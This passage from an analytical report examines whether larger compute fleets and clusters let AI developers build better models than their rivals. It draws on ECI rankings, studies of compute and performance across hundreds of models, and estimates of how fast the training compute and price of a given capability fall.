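| December 2025 | December 2025 | 0.9 | 8.3% |
| December 2024 | December 2025 | 0.6 | 35% |
| December 2025 | August 2026 | 0.6 | 35% |

The 0.9 is the strongest result for the claim, but it compares models with fleets that OpenAI and the others had mostly not finished building when they trained those models. Allowing for the delay brings it back to 0.6. The results also depend on how the fleets are estimated. Estimating OpenAI's 2024 fleet from its spending instead of its power moves OpenAI ahead of DeepMind and raises the 2024 figure to 0.7. The latest figure is also about 0.7 if Anthropic and OpenAI share first place, as in November 2026, and the others keep their August order.

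The correlation treats a 3 percent lead in compute the same as a 170 percent lead, while claim 3 is only about large leads. The five developers form ten pairs at each date, or 20 in all for the two comparisons that allow for delay. In four of these pairs, one developer had at least twice the other's compute, and the developer with more compute later had the better model each time, though in one case Gemini 3.7 Flash beat Grok 4.6 by only a point. In the 16 pairs with smaller gaps, the developer with more compute had the better model ten times, which is little better than chance. The pairs overlap, so they are far from 20 independent tests, but they suggest that a twofold lead in compute has some effect on which developer has the better model and a smaller lead has very little.

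Gaps in compute and in ECI scores can also be expressed in months. OpenAI's fleet quadrupled each year, so a developer with half as much compute had as much as OpenAI had six months earlier. The delay in months is 12 × ln(ratio) ÷ ln(4), where the ratio is OpenAI's fleet divided by the developer's. The best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year, so a 7-point gap is about six months.

| Months behind OpenAI | By fleet, December 2025 | By ECI, December 2025 | By ECI, August 2026 |
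|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 4 | 1 ahead |
| Meta | 5 | 19 | 6 |
| SpaceXAI | 9 | 7 | 5 |

For December 2025, the two measures agree to within two months for every developer except Meta. Eight months later, Meta had moved close to the position its fleet would predict. But Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI with about a third less compute, and SpaceXAI was closer to the frontier than its fleet would predict. These figures are rough because a margin of error of three ECI points equals two and a half months.

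### The largest cluster instead of the fleet

The forecasts were mostly about clusters, where the evidence supports them less. At the end of 2024, xAI (now SpaceXAI) had the largest cluster, Colossus 1, which Epoch AI estimates had the equivalent of about 167,000 H100s. Meta had announced a cluster of 100,000 H100s for its frontier models. xAI and Meta had the weakest models of the five developers.

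No one has published comparable figures for all of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, but the correlation can still be bounded. If none of the three had a single cluster bigger than Meta's, they take ranks 3 to 5 in some order. Depending on the order, ρ is between −0.5 and −0.9, which means that under this assumption bigger clusters went with worse models.

The negative correlation is partly due to the delay between building a cluster and releasing models trained on it. By July 2025 xAI had released Grok 4, which was half a point behind OpenAI's best model and ahead of Google's and Anthropic's. The correlation between cluster size in late 2024 and model quality in July 2025 is between −0.4 and 0.2, so the relationship is no longer clearly negative, but there is no sign of a positive one. Colossus 1 plausibly helped xAI, founded only in 2023, catch up with much older rivals, but Meta's cluster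 did not do the same for Meta.

Anthropic is the strongest example in favor of the forecast. Amazon's New Carlisle site, built for Anthropic, was the largest in the world from mid-2025 until Colossus 2 passed it around the middle of 2026. Claude Fable 5 reached the top of the index in June 2026. If Anthropic trained the model at New Carlisle, the largest cluster did produce the best model, about a year after the site became the largest. But Anthropic also rents many Nvidia chips and Google's TPU chips, so it could have trained the model elsewhere.

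By December 2026 the largest sites were SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, OpenAI's Abilene and New Carlisle, in that order. Anthropic and OpenAI were tied for the best model, and SpaceXAI was behind both. Google and Meta are hard to rank this way because they divide their sites among their AI labs, other products and, in Google's case, outside customers. Models trained on the expanded Colossus 2, which Musk has set as his own test, will probably appear in 2027.

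### Colossus 1, leased to a rival

In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, and part of Colossus 2, to Anthropic. Colossus 1 has over 220,000 Nvidia chips, equivalent to about 280,000 H100s. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, which is more than twice its 2025 cloud bill. Soon afterwards SpaceX agreed to rent 110,000 chips to Google for $920 million a month from October, and a smaller amount of capacity to the startup Reflection AI.

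If the chips in the Google deal are from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, as Epoch AI presumes, they come to about 280,000 H100e and Google pays about $4.50 per H100e-hour, compared with $1.30 to $1.60 for long contracts in August 2025. At Google's price, Anthropic's $15 billion would rent about 380,000 H100e, which is all of Colossus 1 plus about 100,000 more. Renting out Colossus 1 at that price would repay the about $7 billion SpaceX had spent on its hardware in about eight months.

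There are two explanations for why a company that wanted to win the race would rent its first big cluster to a rival. The first is that SpaceX had found a better business in renting out chips. Chip rental prices had risen by about 30 percent in 2026, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) names Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely cause. Anthropic's yearly revenue rate had grown from $9 billion to $30 billion in one quarter, and it needed chips at once. SpaceX was expanding Colossus 2, so it could rent out the older site and still give its own lab more compute than before. After the lease, SpaceXAI had about 1.1 million H100e, up from 635,000 in December.

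On the other account, SpaceXAI had more compute than it could use well. Its best model in April 2026 was about eight months behind OpenAI's, and weak models attract few customers who would use the compute. A lab that believed more chips would close that gap should have been reluctant to sell any, especially to a company ahead of it.

The figures fit both accounts, and both are probably partly true. SpaceXAI's later progress counts somewhat against the idea that a lack of compute was holding it back. By mid-August it had cut its lag behind the best model to a little over five months, without Colossus 1. It had also bought Cursor and developed models with Cursor's team, so the improvement may have had little to do with its own chips.

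The lease also shows that having a better model can lead to having more compute. Anthropic had less compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025 and still took the lead in June. Its revenue then paid for more compute, and its compute spending was due to double from about $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second. Some forecasters expected Anthropic and OpenAI to have 5 to 6 GW each by the end of 2026. If they were right, the two developers with the best models would also have the largest fleets by then, but this would not prove that the fleets came first.

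### Meta: chips without a matching model

Meta owned about a tenth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI rented in total. In July 2024 it had released Llama 3.1 405B, trained on 16,000 H100s. The training run used about twice the compute of GPT-4's and was one of the largest known at the time. Meta then trained Llama 4 Behemoth on 32,000 H100s, about a third of the cluster it had built for such work, but never released it. The best Llama 4 model it released, in April 2025, scored 133 on the ECI, a level OpenAI had passed seven months earlier. Meta released nothing better for the rest of the year, while its lab's compute roughly quadrupled.

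Compute can't explain why SpaceXAI's Grok 4 was 14 points ahead of Meta's best model, the equivalent of a year of progress. Most of Meta's investment in 2025 went to its core business, so its lab may never have had that much compute. The estimate for the lab is very uncertain, and it could have had as few as 606,000 H100e at the end of 2025, but even that was about what SpaceXAI had.

In mid-2025 Meta reorganized its AI work. It spent about $15 billion on a deal that brought in the chief executive of the data company Scale AI, offered researchers very large pay packages, and promised them more compute per head than any other lab. The first model to follow, Muse Spark, scored 152.6 in April 2026, 19.5 points above Llama 4 a year earlier. The frontier normally rises by about 14 points a year, but Meta was still about five months behind it. Meta changed its staff, management and compute at about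 the same time, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Its models did not improve in the year its compute grew, which suggests that more chips were not enough by themselves.

### Google DeepMind: a large fleet and brief leads

Google probably owns more AI compute than any other company, about a quarter of the world's total. DeepMind has led the ECI twice, for 16 days in the spring of 2025 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and for 23 days that autumn with Gemini 3 Pro. By August 2026 its best model was about five months behind Anthropic's. Google rents some of its chips to Anthropic, so it supplies part of the computing power behind Anthropic's model.

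DeepMind had its best year in 2025, when its top score rose by 18 points, its compute fleet nearly quadrupled, and it cut OpenAI's lead from more than seven points to two. But by Epoch AI's median estimates, OpenAI's fleet grew slightly faster that year, so DeepMind did not narrow the gap by adding compute faster. By mid-August 2026, DeepMind's top score had risen by four more points and OpenAI's by almost seven, so OpenAI had regained part of its lead.

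DeepMind's case supports a modest version of the claim, that a lab does better when it gets more compute than it had before. It doesn't settle whether the lab does better than its rivals, which were adding compute at the same time. Google's total compute isn't the relevant figure, because it is about three times what DeepMind uses. Despite that total, Google was short enough of chips to rent more from SpaceX.

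### What the fleet totals leave out

Defenders of the forecasts can reply that total compute doesn't measure research compute, since much of it serves customers. In 2025, OpenAI used half of its compute, roughly 900,000 H100e, for research and training. Anthropic spent more than half of its compute budget on research and training, which implies at least 600,000 H100e. DeepMind may have used about a million, based on the $16.8 billion that its parent company, Alphabet, spent on shared activities that are mostly AI research. Epoch AI treats that spending as weak evidence. If these figures are about right, the three leading developers were closer in research compute than in total compute, and DeepMind may have had more research compute than OpenAI.

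This reply could defend the claim in some cases. Anthropic's overtaking of OpenAI looks less surprising if OpenAI had at most 1.5 times as much research compute. But the reply makes SpaceXAI's position harder to explain. SpaceXAI probably spent more on research than on serving users in 2024, and if it did the same in 2025, it may have had about as much research compute as Meta and not much less than Anthropic.

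Final training runs are an even smaller part of the total. Denain and Wu estimated that they took a little under a tenth of research compute in 2024. At that share, OpenAI's final runs in 2025 would have used about 90,000 H100e running all year, or a seventh of the compute that SpaceXAI had at the end of that year. All five developers therefore had enough compute for a final run as large as the leader's. A smaller fleet left less compute for experiments, but fleet size doesn't measure how many experiments a company ran or how good they were.

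The forecasts, though, were about clusters and fleets, which outsiders can count. If the claim holds only for research compute, a company's construction plans are a much weaker guide to who will lead than the forecasters supposed. Denain and Wu expected stock market listings to bring better data on research compute. SpaceX has since gone public, and Anthropic's listing was set for November 19, so both companies' accounts may soon make it possible to test the claim for research compute.

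## Studies of compute and performance across hundreds of models

Five developers are too few to show how much compute matters, so researchers have also compared hundreds of models. They credit compute with most of the improvement in the best models between 2022 and early 2025, when the largest training runs grew by a factor of hundreds or thousands. But at the end of 2025 the leading American developers had computing fleets within a factor of three of each other in size. A gap that small usually matters less than differences in efficiency between models, even models from the same company. These studies therefore give much stronger support to the forecast that more compute would bring better models than to the forecast that the developer with the most compute would win.

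### A regression on 809 models

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson of MIT studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They measured performance by each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning, corrected for lucky guesses. They estimated training compute as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the network's weights) and D is the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 is roughly the number of operations each parameter needs for each token.

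They then fitted this equation:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

Here y is the score as a fraction and c is training compute. The left side is the log-odds of a right answer. It is 0 at a score of 50 percent and has no upper limit, so it can keep rising in a straight line as compute grows.

| Term | What it captures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| β₀ | The starting level | Has no meaning by itself |
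| β × log₁₀(c) | Training compute | 0.79 for each tenfold increase |
| δ | Progress that all developers share, from the period of the model's release | 0.69 for July 2024 to March 2025, compared with October 2022 to September 2023 |
| ν | A developer's lasting advantage, or "secret sauce" | From 0.28 for DeepSeek to 1.41 for Microsoft and Nvidia, compared with small developers |
| ε | Everything else about a model, including errors in the data | A gap of about 1.3 between the 10th and 90th percentiles |

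Dividing any of these effects by 0.789 gives the number of tenfold increases in compute that would have the same effect. For shared progress, 0.692 ÷ 0.789 = 0.877, and 10 to the power 0.877 is 7.5, so matching a late-2024 score in early 2023 would have taken 7.5 times as much compute. The gain wasn't steady, because the estimate had already reached 0.70 in the middle period and showed no further progress after that.

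The same conversion makes DeepSeek 2.3 times as compute-efficient as small developers and Microsoft about 60 times. Efficiency also varies widely within companies. After allowing for the developer and the period, a model at the 90th percentile performed as well as a model at the 10th percentile would have with 41 times more compute. When the researchers repeated the work with MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, the gap was 186-fold.

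### Where the 80 to 90 percent comes from

Mertens and his coauthors wrote that compute explains 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier. They got this figure by splitting up the scores of two models. The exact shares are 77 percent for Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, and 88 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best of the last. The change between the two shares is easier to interpret than the shares themselves.

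| Llama 2 70B (30.2 percent) to GPT-4.5 (84.6 percent) | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| About 5,000 times more compute | +2.9 |
| Shared algorithmic progress | +0.7 |
| OpenAI's efficiency compared with Meta's | +0.3 |
| The models themselves | −1.3 |
| Total | +2.5 |

Compute accounts for more than the whole gain, because GPT-4.5 did worse than the regression predicts for an OpenAI model of its size.

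Compute explained much less of the variation among all 809 models, at 32 percent, and 47 percent remained unexplained. The researchers estimated each factor's share by adding the factors to the regression in every possible order and averaging how much each one improved the fit. They reported that developer effects explained 14 to 18 percent, but that range holds only for the two broad samples, which are all 809 models and the 122 from major developers. When they split the 122 into larger and smaller models, the share was as high as 34 percent.

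Below the frontier, efficiency mattered more than scale. Among major developers, the compute of the smallest model to reach a corrected score of 15 percent fell 50-fold, from 10²³·¹ FLOP for Google's Flan-UL2 to 10²¹·⁴ FLOP for Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Shared progress and developers' own methods contributed about equally to the drop.

### What a lead in compute buys

With a coefficient of 0.79, a model that scores 50 percent would be expected to score 69 percent with ten times the compute and 56 percent with twice the compute. A score of 50 percent is odds of 1 to 1, and a tenfold increase multiplies the odds by e^0.789, or 2.2. A doubling is 0.301 of a tenfold increase on a log scale, so it adds 0.24 to the log-odds and multiplies the odds by 1.27.

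The 41-fold scatter shows how often a lead of that size would decide which model is better. If the scatter follows a bell curve, its standard deviation is about 0.5 in log-odds, and the difference between two models has a standard deviation of about 0.7. For two models from equally efficient developers in the same period, that gives:

| Compute advantage | Expected score if the rival gets 50 percent | Chance that the model with more compute scores higher |
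|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 56% | 63% |
| 3 times | 59% | 70% |
| 10 times | 69% | 87% |
| 100 times | 83% | 99% |
| 5,000 times | 95% | Nearly 100% |

The chances in the last column are rough, and the real ones are probably somewhat higher because some of the scatter is error in the compute estimates. On the other hand, extra compute seems to improve performance less at large scale. For the 61 largest models from major developers, the coefficient was only 0.47, so ten times the compute takes a model from 50 percent to 61 percent. The comparison of the five American developers fits the table fairly well. In the 16 pairs where compute differed by less than a factor of two, the developer with more compute had the better model 10 times.

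This is why people on both sides of the argument can cite the same paper. Robotics and Automation News (2026) reported that language models had improved mainly because of massive computing power, not secret techniques. That is a fair account of progress over a 5,000-fold range of compute. Mertens and his coauthors also concluded that any company or country is unlikely to stay dominant without better access to compute. But someone who doubts that compute decides the race can point out that a twofold lead adds 0.24 to the log-odds, while the gap between a company's more and less efficient models is about five times that. One side is explaining why the best model of 2025 beat the best model of 2023, while the other is explaining why one company's model beat another's in the same month.

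The regression's estimates for the leading companies are too imprecise to answer the second question. The developer effects are 0.81 for OpenAI, 0.74 for Anthropic and 0.89 for xAI, with standard errors of about 0.7. None of the three differs detectably from the average small developer, and the largest gap between them is equivalent to only about a 1.5-fold difference in compute.

Compute and algorithms have improved together over time, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed. To isolate the effect of compute, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families, each of which used one training recipe. On average, capability on their scale rose by 0.168 for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute, or 0.12 for each doubling. The frontier was rising by 0.55 a year, so a doubling of compute was equivalent to about two and a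 half months of progress, and a tenfold lead to about eight months.

By the same arithmetic, a developer would need about 26 times its rival's training compute to get a one-year lead from compute alone. This number is very uncertain, since the three families give figures from about 16 to nearly 100, but even a 16-fold gap is far larger than any between the leading American developers. Claim 5 defines a lasting lead as a year or more, so a lasting lead would have to come mostly from something other than a bigger training run.

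These studies leave out the compute that developers spend on experiments, so the forecasts can still be defended. If experiments produce better methods, as Anthropic argues, then part of the "secret sauce" is compute that the regression doesn't measure, and a large fleet helps more than the table implies. But the regression may also credit compute with some gains that came from other sources, because companies that trained larger models in these years also hired more researchers and bought more data.

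### The best score a budget can buy

Mertens and his coauthors estimated what a typical model achieves with a given amount of compute, but a race depends on the best models. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimated something closer to the best attainable score. It gathered about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026, nearly all open-weight, and fitted an S-shaped curve to each benchmark so that about 98 percent of models at any level of pre-training compute score below it.

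The study used the 98th percentile instead of the record because records can be flukes. A version of Llama 3.2 1B that its maker named "Benchmaxx" scored 48 percent on MATH Level 5, while the next-best version scored 8 percent.

To see whether better methods were raising the curve, they fitted it to the models of one period and checked it against those of the next. These are the results for a pre-training budget of 10²⁴ FLOP:

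| Benchmark | What it tests | Near-best score at 10²⁴ FLOP | Did the curve hold for later models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 83% | Mostly |
| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks | 70% | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge | 56% | Yes |
| MATH Level 5 | Competition mathematics | 54% | No, it kept rising |
| MuSR | Reasoning in several steps | 54% | Yes |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% | Yes |

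On four of the six benchmarks, the share of later models below the curve was within two percentage points of the expected share. Better post-training therefore did little to raise the best score achievable with a given compute budget, which is the best evidence in these studies that compute sets a limit. A developer with a small compute budget could not have matched one with a much larger budget on MMLU-Pro through post-training alone.

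The near-best score on MATH Level 5 for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3 percent at the start of the data to 94 percent at the end. On MMLU-Pro it rose only from 15 to 52 percent, and larger models kept their advantage. Whether a small developer can catch up by using better methods therefore depends on what the benchmark measures.

These curves describe models far from the frontier. Grok 4 used about 500 times as much compute as the budget in the table. Zhang and colleagues also examined the smaller public data on frontier models, where scores on GPQA's hardest questions still rose with compute, but scores on MATH Level 5 and a mock mathematics contest did not.

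Epoch AI's data give similar slopes. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) found that scores on GPQA Diamond rise by about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute above 10²⁴ FLOP. On MATH Level 5 the gain is about 17 points, with much more noise. At those rates, a doubling of compute corresponds to a gain of four or five points.

Individual models often depart from the trend. In the table of models that Epoch AI published with these results, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B scored 58 percent on MATH Level 5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored 45 percent. Meta had released its model only two months earlier and trained it with about five times as much compute. Based on the trend, Meta's model should have scored 12 points higher than Alibaba's.

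### Problems with the compute estimates

The weakest part of these studies is the measure of compute, especially for the models that matter most to the race. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose enough to calculate it. Epoch AI's table has no estimate for any Claude model, GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro, so Denain's trend leaves out many of the best models of 2024. Even the estimate for GPT-4 has a 90 percent range from 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a more than fivefold difference that is wider than the gap between any two of the leading American developers' fleets.

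Mertens and his coauthors had no compute data for 16 models, so they used estimates from LifeArchitect.AI, a website that tracks AI models, and acknowledged that these are very uncertain. The estimate for GPT-4.5, about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, is almost certainly too high. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At the top of both ranges, with the chips running at 35 percent of peak speed, the run would have used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, an eighth of the figure in the regression. Compute at the frontier would then have grown about 600-fold instead of 5,000-fold. With the other estimates unchanged, compute would contribute 2.2 of the 2.5 log-odds instead of 2.9. The paper's conclusion about the frontier would still hold, and GPT-4.5 would look less inefficient.

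They also repeated the analysis without the 16 models, to show that the result doesn't depend on guesses. The best late model is then DeepSeek-V3, which scored 73.2 percent and used 10²⁵·⁸ FLOP, about 80 times the compute of Llama 2 70B. They still found that compute was the main source of frontier progress.

This check seems to rest on a mistake. The figure of 10²⁵·⁸ matches 6 × N × D calculated with all 671 billion of DeepSeek-V3's parameters and its 14.8 trillion training tokens. But DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only about 37 billion of those parameters for each token. Epoch AI counts only the active parameters of such models, which here gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or four times the compute of Llama 2 70B. Compute would then explain only about 0.5 of the 1.8 log-odds difference between the two models. Correcting one model doesn't overturn a regression on 809,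 but it does mean the evidence for the effect of compute at the frontier comes mostly from closed models whose compute nobody outside the companies knows. It would also raise the estimate of DeepSeek's efficiency, which is currently the lowest of the ten major developers'.

The 50-fold fall in compute for a fixed score has a similar problem. Nvidia's Minitron 4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, used only 10²¹·⁴ FLOP and saw about 100 billion tokens, far too few to train it from scratch. Nvidia made it by cutting down a larger model and distilling the original into the smaller one, and the FLOP figure leaves out the larger model's training. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models for this reason. Microsoft's high efficiency also comes at least partly from larger models, which wrote some of the text used to train its small Phi models.

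The sample is also less varied than its size suggests. Most of the data came from a leaderboard on which 770 models descend from only 211 base models and have the same training compute as their bases. Many are adaptations of the same few open-weight models by hobbyists or small companies. Differences among models with the same base can't be due to compute, which helps explain why so much variation remains unexplained.

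### A benchmark near its limit, and models that reason

A saturating benchmark makes it hard to tell the best models apart. Converting scores to log-odds helps only if a perfect score is possible, and errors in a benchmark can make one impossible. If the highest achievable score on MMLU-Pro were 90 percent, GPT-4.5's score of 84.6 percent would be about 2.7 in log-odds instead of 1.7. Mertens and his coauthors tried two other curve shapes and got similar results, but a curve can't recover differences that the test no longer measures. Zhang and colleagues found that an older set of six benchmarks had stopped separating models during the leaderboard's lifetime, and on five of them more compute then brought little or no gain.

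Mertens and his coauthors also excluded ten reasoning models, including o1, because their measure leaves out the compute that such models use when they answer. When they put those models back, compute was still the largest factor at the frontier, but its share was smaller. Epoch AI found that since September 2024, models that don't reason have gained 6 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 14 for the frontier. A study without reasoning models therefore misses more than half of the frontier's recent gains.

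GPT-4.5 is the best model in the regression, but Ho and colleagues put it below o1, o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on their scale. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. GPT-5 later outperformed GPT-4.5 despite having a smaller final training run.

Newer studies suggest that pre-training compute will predict rank less well over time. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fitted a law for how to divide a budget between pre-training and reinforcement learning. The best share for reinforcement learning grew from about 20 percent for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28 percent for one with 680 million. These models are tiny, and nobody knows whether the trend continues at the frontier. If it does, a measure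 based on pre-training tokens would leave out a growing part of the budget.

Scores also depend on how much compute the tester allows for each answer. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested frontier models on seven benchmarks with more compute per answer than usual. Scores kept rising well past the usual amount on FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam (a very hard general exam) and tests of hacking skill, but rose much less on medical questions and software engineering. On the harder tests, a model could therefore beat a rival that had more training compute because the tester let it work longer.

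## How fast the cost of a given capability fell

Once one developer reaches a level of ability, others can usually reach it later for much less money. Estimates of how much the training compute needed for a given level falls each year range from about threefold to about 60-fold, and tenfold is a reasonable middle figure. At that rate, matching a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in two years, so a lead on any particular capability doesn't last long. But the leader's costs fall too, so how cheaply others can catch up is a poor guide to who will reach the next level first.

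### Training cost and the price of use

To measure the fall, researchers pick a level of ability, usually a benchmark score, and list the models that reached it in order of release. They keep only the record holders, meaning the models that needed less training compute than every earlier model at that level, and fit a line to the logarithm of compute over time. If compute falls by a factor r each year, it halves every

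12 × ln 2 ÷ ln r months

which is about eight months for a threefold fall and under four months for a tenfold one.

Other researchers track the lowest price at which a customer can get a given score. Price behaves differently from training cost because a developer can spread the cost of training over all its users but pays for inference every time someone uses the model, as Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* points out.

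The cost of training a model to a given capability can fall while the cost of using it rises. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), written by Aaron Scher for MIRI, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, compares two Alibaba models released seven and a half months apart. The newer one did better with an eleventh of the training compute. But it is a reasoning model that writes about seven times as much text, so running it through ten benchmarks cost roughly $38, compared with $3.40 for the older one. That is about 11 times as much, though prices vary between the companies that host these models.

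### Estimates for training

In the best-known estimate, Ho and colleagues found in 2024 that the compute needed to pre-train a model to a given capability fell threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. They also concluded that better algorithms had mattered less than more compute over that period. A later recalculation with updated data put the 95 percent interval for the annual fall at 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

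In 2025, Ho and colleagues, a different team, used the scale that combines many benchmarks. They fitted

C = k × ln F + b

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute and b is the quality of its methods and data. They took k from the Llama models, as the previous section described, and then found that b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. Dividing by k gives the annual fall in compute for a fixed capability:

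e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The result depends heavily on k. The first two Llama families imply a four- or fivefold fall and Llama 3.1 implies a 20-fold one, and the team could not explain the difference. The frontier rose by 0.55 a year, so better methods and data account for a little over half of the rise. A developer that adopted them without ever enlarging its training runs would have improved at about half the frontier's pace.

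Scher applied the record-holder method to models from 2023 to 2025, using Epoch AI's compute estimates and an index that averages ten benchmarks. The median fall across the capability levels he examined was 16-fold a year. An average weighted toward the levels he trusted was 57-fold, which he rounded to 60 in his title.

In the online discussion, a critic objected that two models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, drove the result. The critic argued that their makers had probably used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any later model would look efficient by comparison. Scher removed both models and reran the analysis. The weighted average fell to 44-fold, the median stayed the same, and the critic withdrew the objection.

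Other objections remained. Newer models are more likely to have been trained for the benchmarks, and reasoning models move part of the cost from training to use. The estimates for single levels also ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, which suggests the method is noisy. Scher's best guess was 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval of 2-fold to 200-fold. He and the critic each forecast how far the compute needed to match a particular 2025 model would fall in a year. Scher expected 20-fold and the critic about 13-fold, so they disagreed less than the exchange suggested.

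*The least understood driver of AI progress* (Anson Ho, Epoch AI, February 2026) shows how noisy these estimates can be. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated over a year, that is a 5¹²-fold fall in the compute needed, or about 244 million-fold. Ho's best guess, after allowing for post-training, was a tenfold fall per year.

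| Estimate | What it covers | Annual fall in training compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Frontier models, mostly pre-training | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI, 2025 | Record holders, 2023–2025 | 20-fold (best guess) | 2 to 200 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | All training compute | 10-fold (best guess) | 2 to 50 |

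The spread also matters for policy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses 2-fold to 6-fold a year, while *The Closing Window* (2026), on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, uses 3-fold to 60-fold. At 60-fold, a legal threshold set in FLOP would be out of date within months.

### The price of using a model

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running a whole benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price any provider charged. The prices, from April 2024 to November 2025, came from archived web pages. Among the best-value models, the price of a given score fell by an estimated 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, 11.7-fold on a mock mathematics contest and 4.7-fold on a software engineering test. The software engineering estimate uses only 13 data points, and its uncertainty interval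 includes no fall.

Some of this fall in price came from competition between sellers. Anyone can host an open-weight model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. For open-weight models, the price of a given score fell about 4.6-fold a year on both GPQA and the mathematics contest. Cheaper chips account for a factor of 1.4, which leaves a factor of about three for better methods.

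Estimates of how fast the price per token fell are much higher, but they are less useful because newer models often use far more tokens to answer the same question. Epoch AI's *LLM inference price trends* found falls of between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, including 40-fold for GPT-4's level on difficult science questions. Epoch AI's latest figure, which David Roodman and Lynette Bye published in September 2026, is that the price of AI is falling 13-fold a year.

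Although the cost of a given capability fell, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, because the best models are larger and reason for longer. Holding the cost of a run fixed roughly halved the rate of improvement among the best-value models on GPQA, but slowed it by less than a fifth on mathematics and software engineering.

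### Gains that need a large scale

The threefold estimate implies that training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and another group at MIT tried to reproduce this gain by experiment. They trained small models, swapped out one improvement at a time and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Together, the improvements they tested, including the transformer, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Including other researchers' estimates for better data, tokenizers and mixture-of-experts designs raises the total to about 76-fold, almost 300 times too small to account for the 22,000-fold gain.

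The MIT group explains the gap by the two changes that help more at larger scale, the transformer and Chinchilla scaling. Suppose a new method follows the scaling law with a larger exponent, β, than the old method's α. Setting the two losses equal gives the factor by which the new method cuts the compute needed:

saving = constant × C^(1 − α/β)

If α is three quarters of β, for example, the saving grows 1.8-fold with every tenfold increase in compute, so a small-scale experiment would greatly understate the saving at large scale.

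They tested this by training transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the compute of notable models in 2023, about 10²² FLOP, they estimated that the switch to transformers reduced the compute needed 352-fold, Chinchilla scaling 3.7-fold, and everything else together 2.6-fold. The total is about 3,400-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The two scale-dependent changes, transformers and Chinchilla scaling, account for 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale.

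This is a long extrapolation, because the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, five orders of magnitude below the target. The group also ran no experiments on data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tested both recipes and data by combining the public model recipes and public datasets of 2019 to 2025 in training runs of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The newer data cut the compute needed 12-fold and the newer recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Together they cut it about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year. Patel and Han think these figures understate the importance of the recipes, because very large training runs would have failed without them.

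Dollar costs at small scale fell slowly too. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares the original GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, with a recent model that matches it for $73. That is a 600-fold fall in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year, including the effect of cheaper chips. All these small-scale rates are well below the estimates for larger models. The difference could arise because progress depends on scale, or because the small experiments leave out post-training and distillation.

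If scale-dependence is the main reason, it favors the developers with the biggest clusters, but gives them only a modest advantage over close rivals. With the exponents in the example above, a developer with a third of the leader's compute would get about three quarters of the leader's saving, while one with a thousandth would get less than a fifth. The effect could shut out small laboratories but do little to separate the leading American developers, who all use transformers and have known about Chinchilla scaling since 2022.

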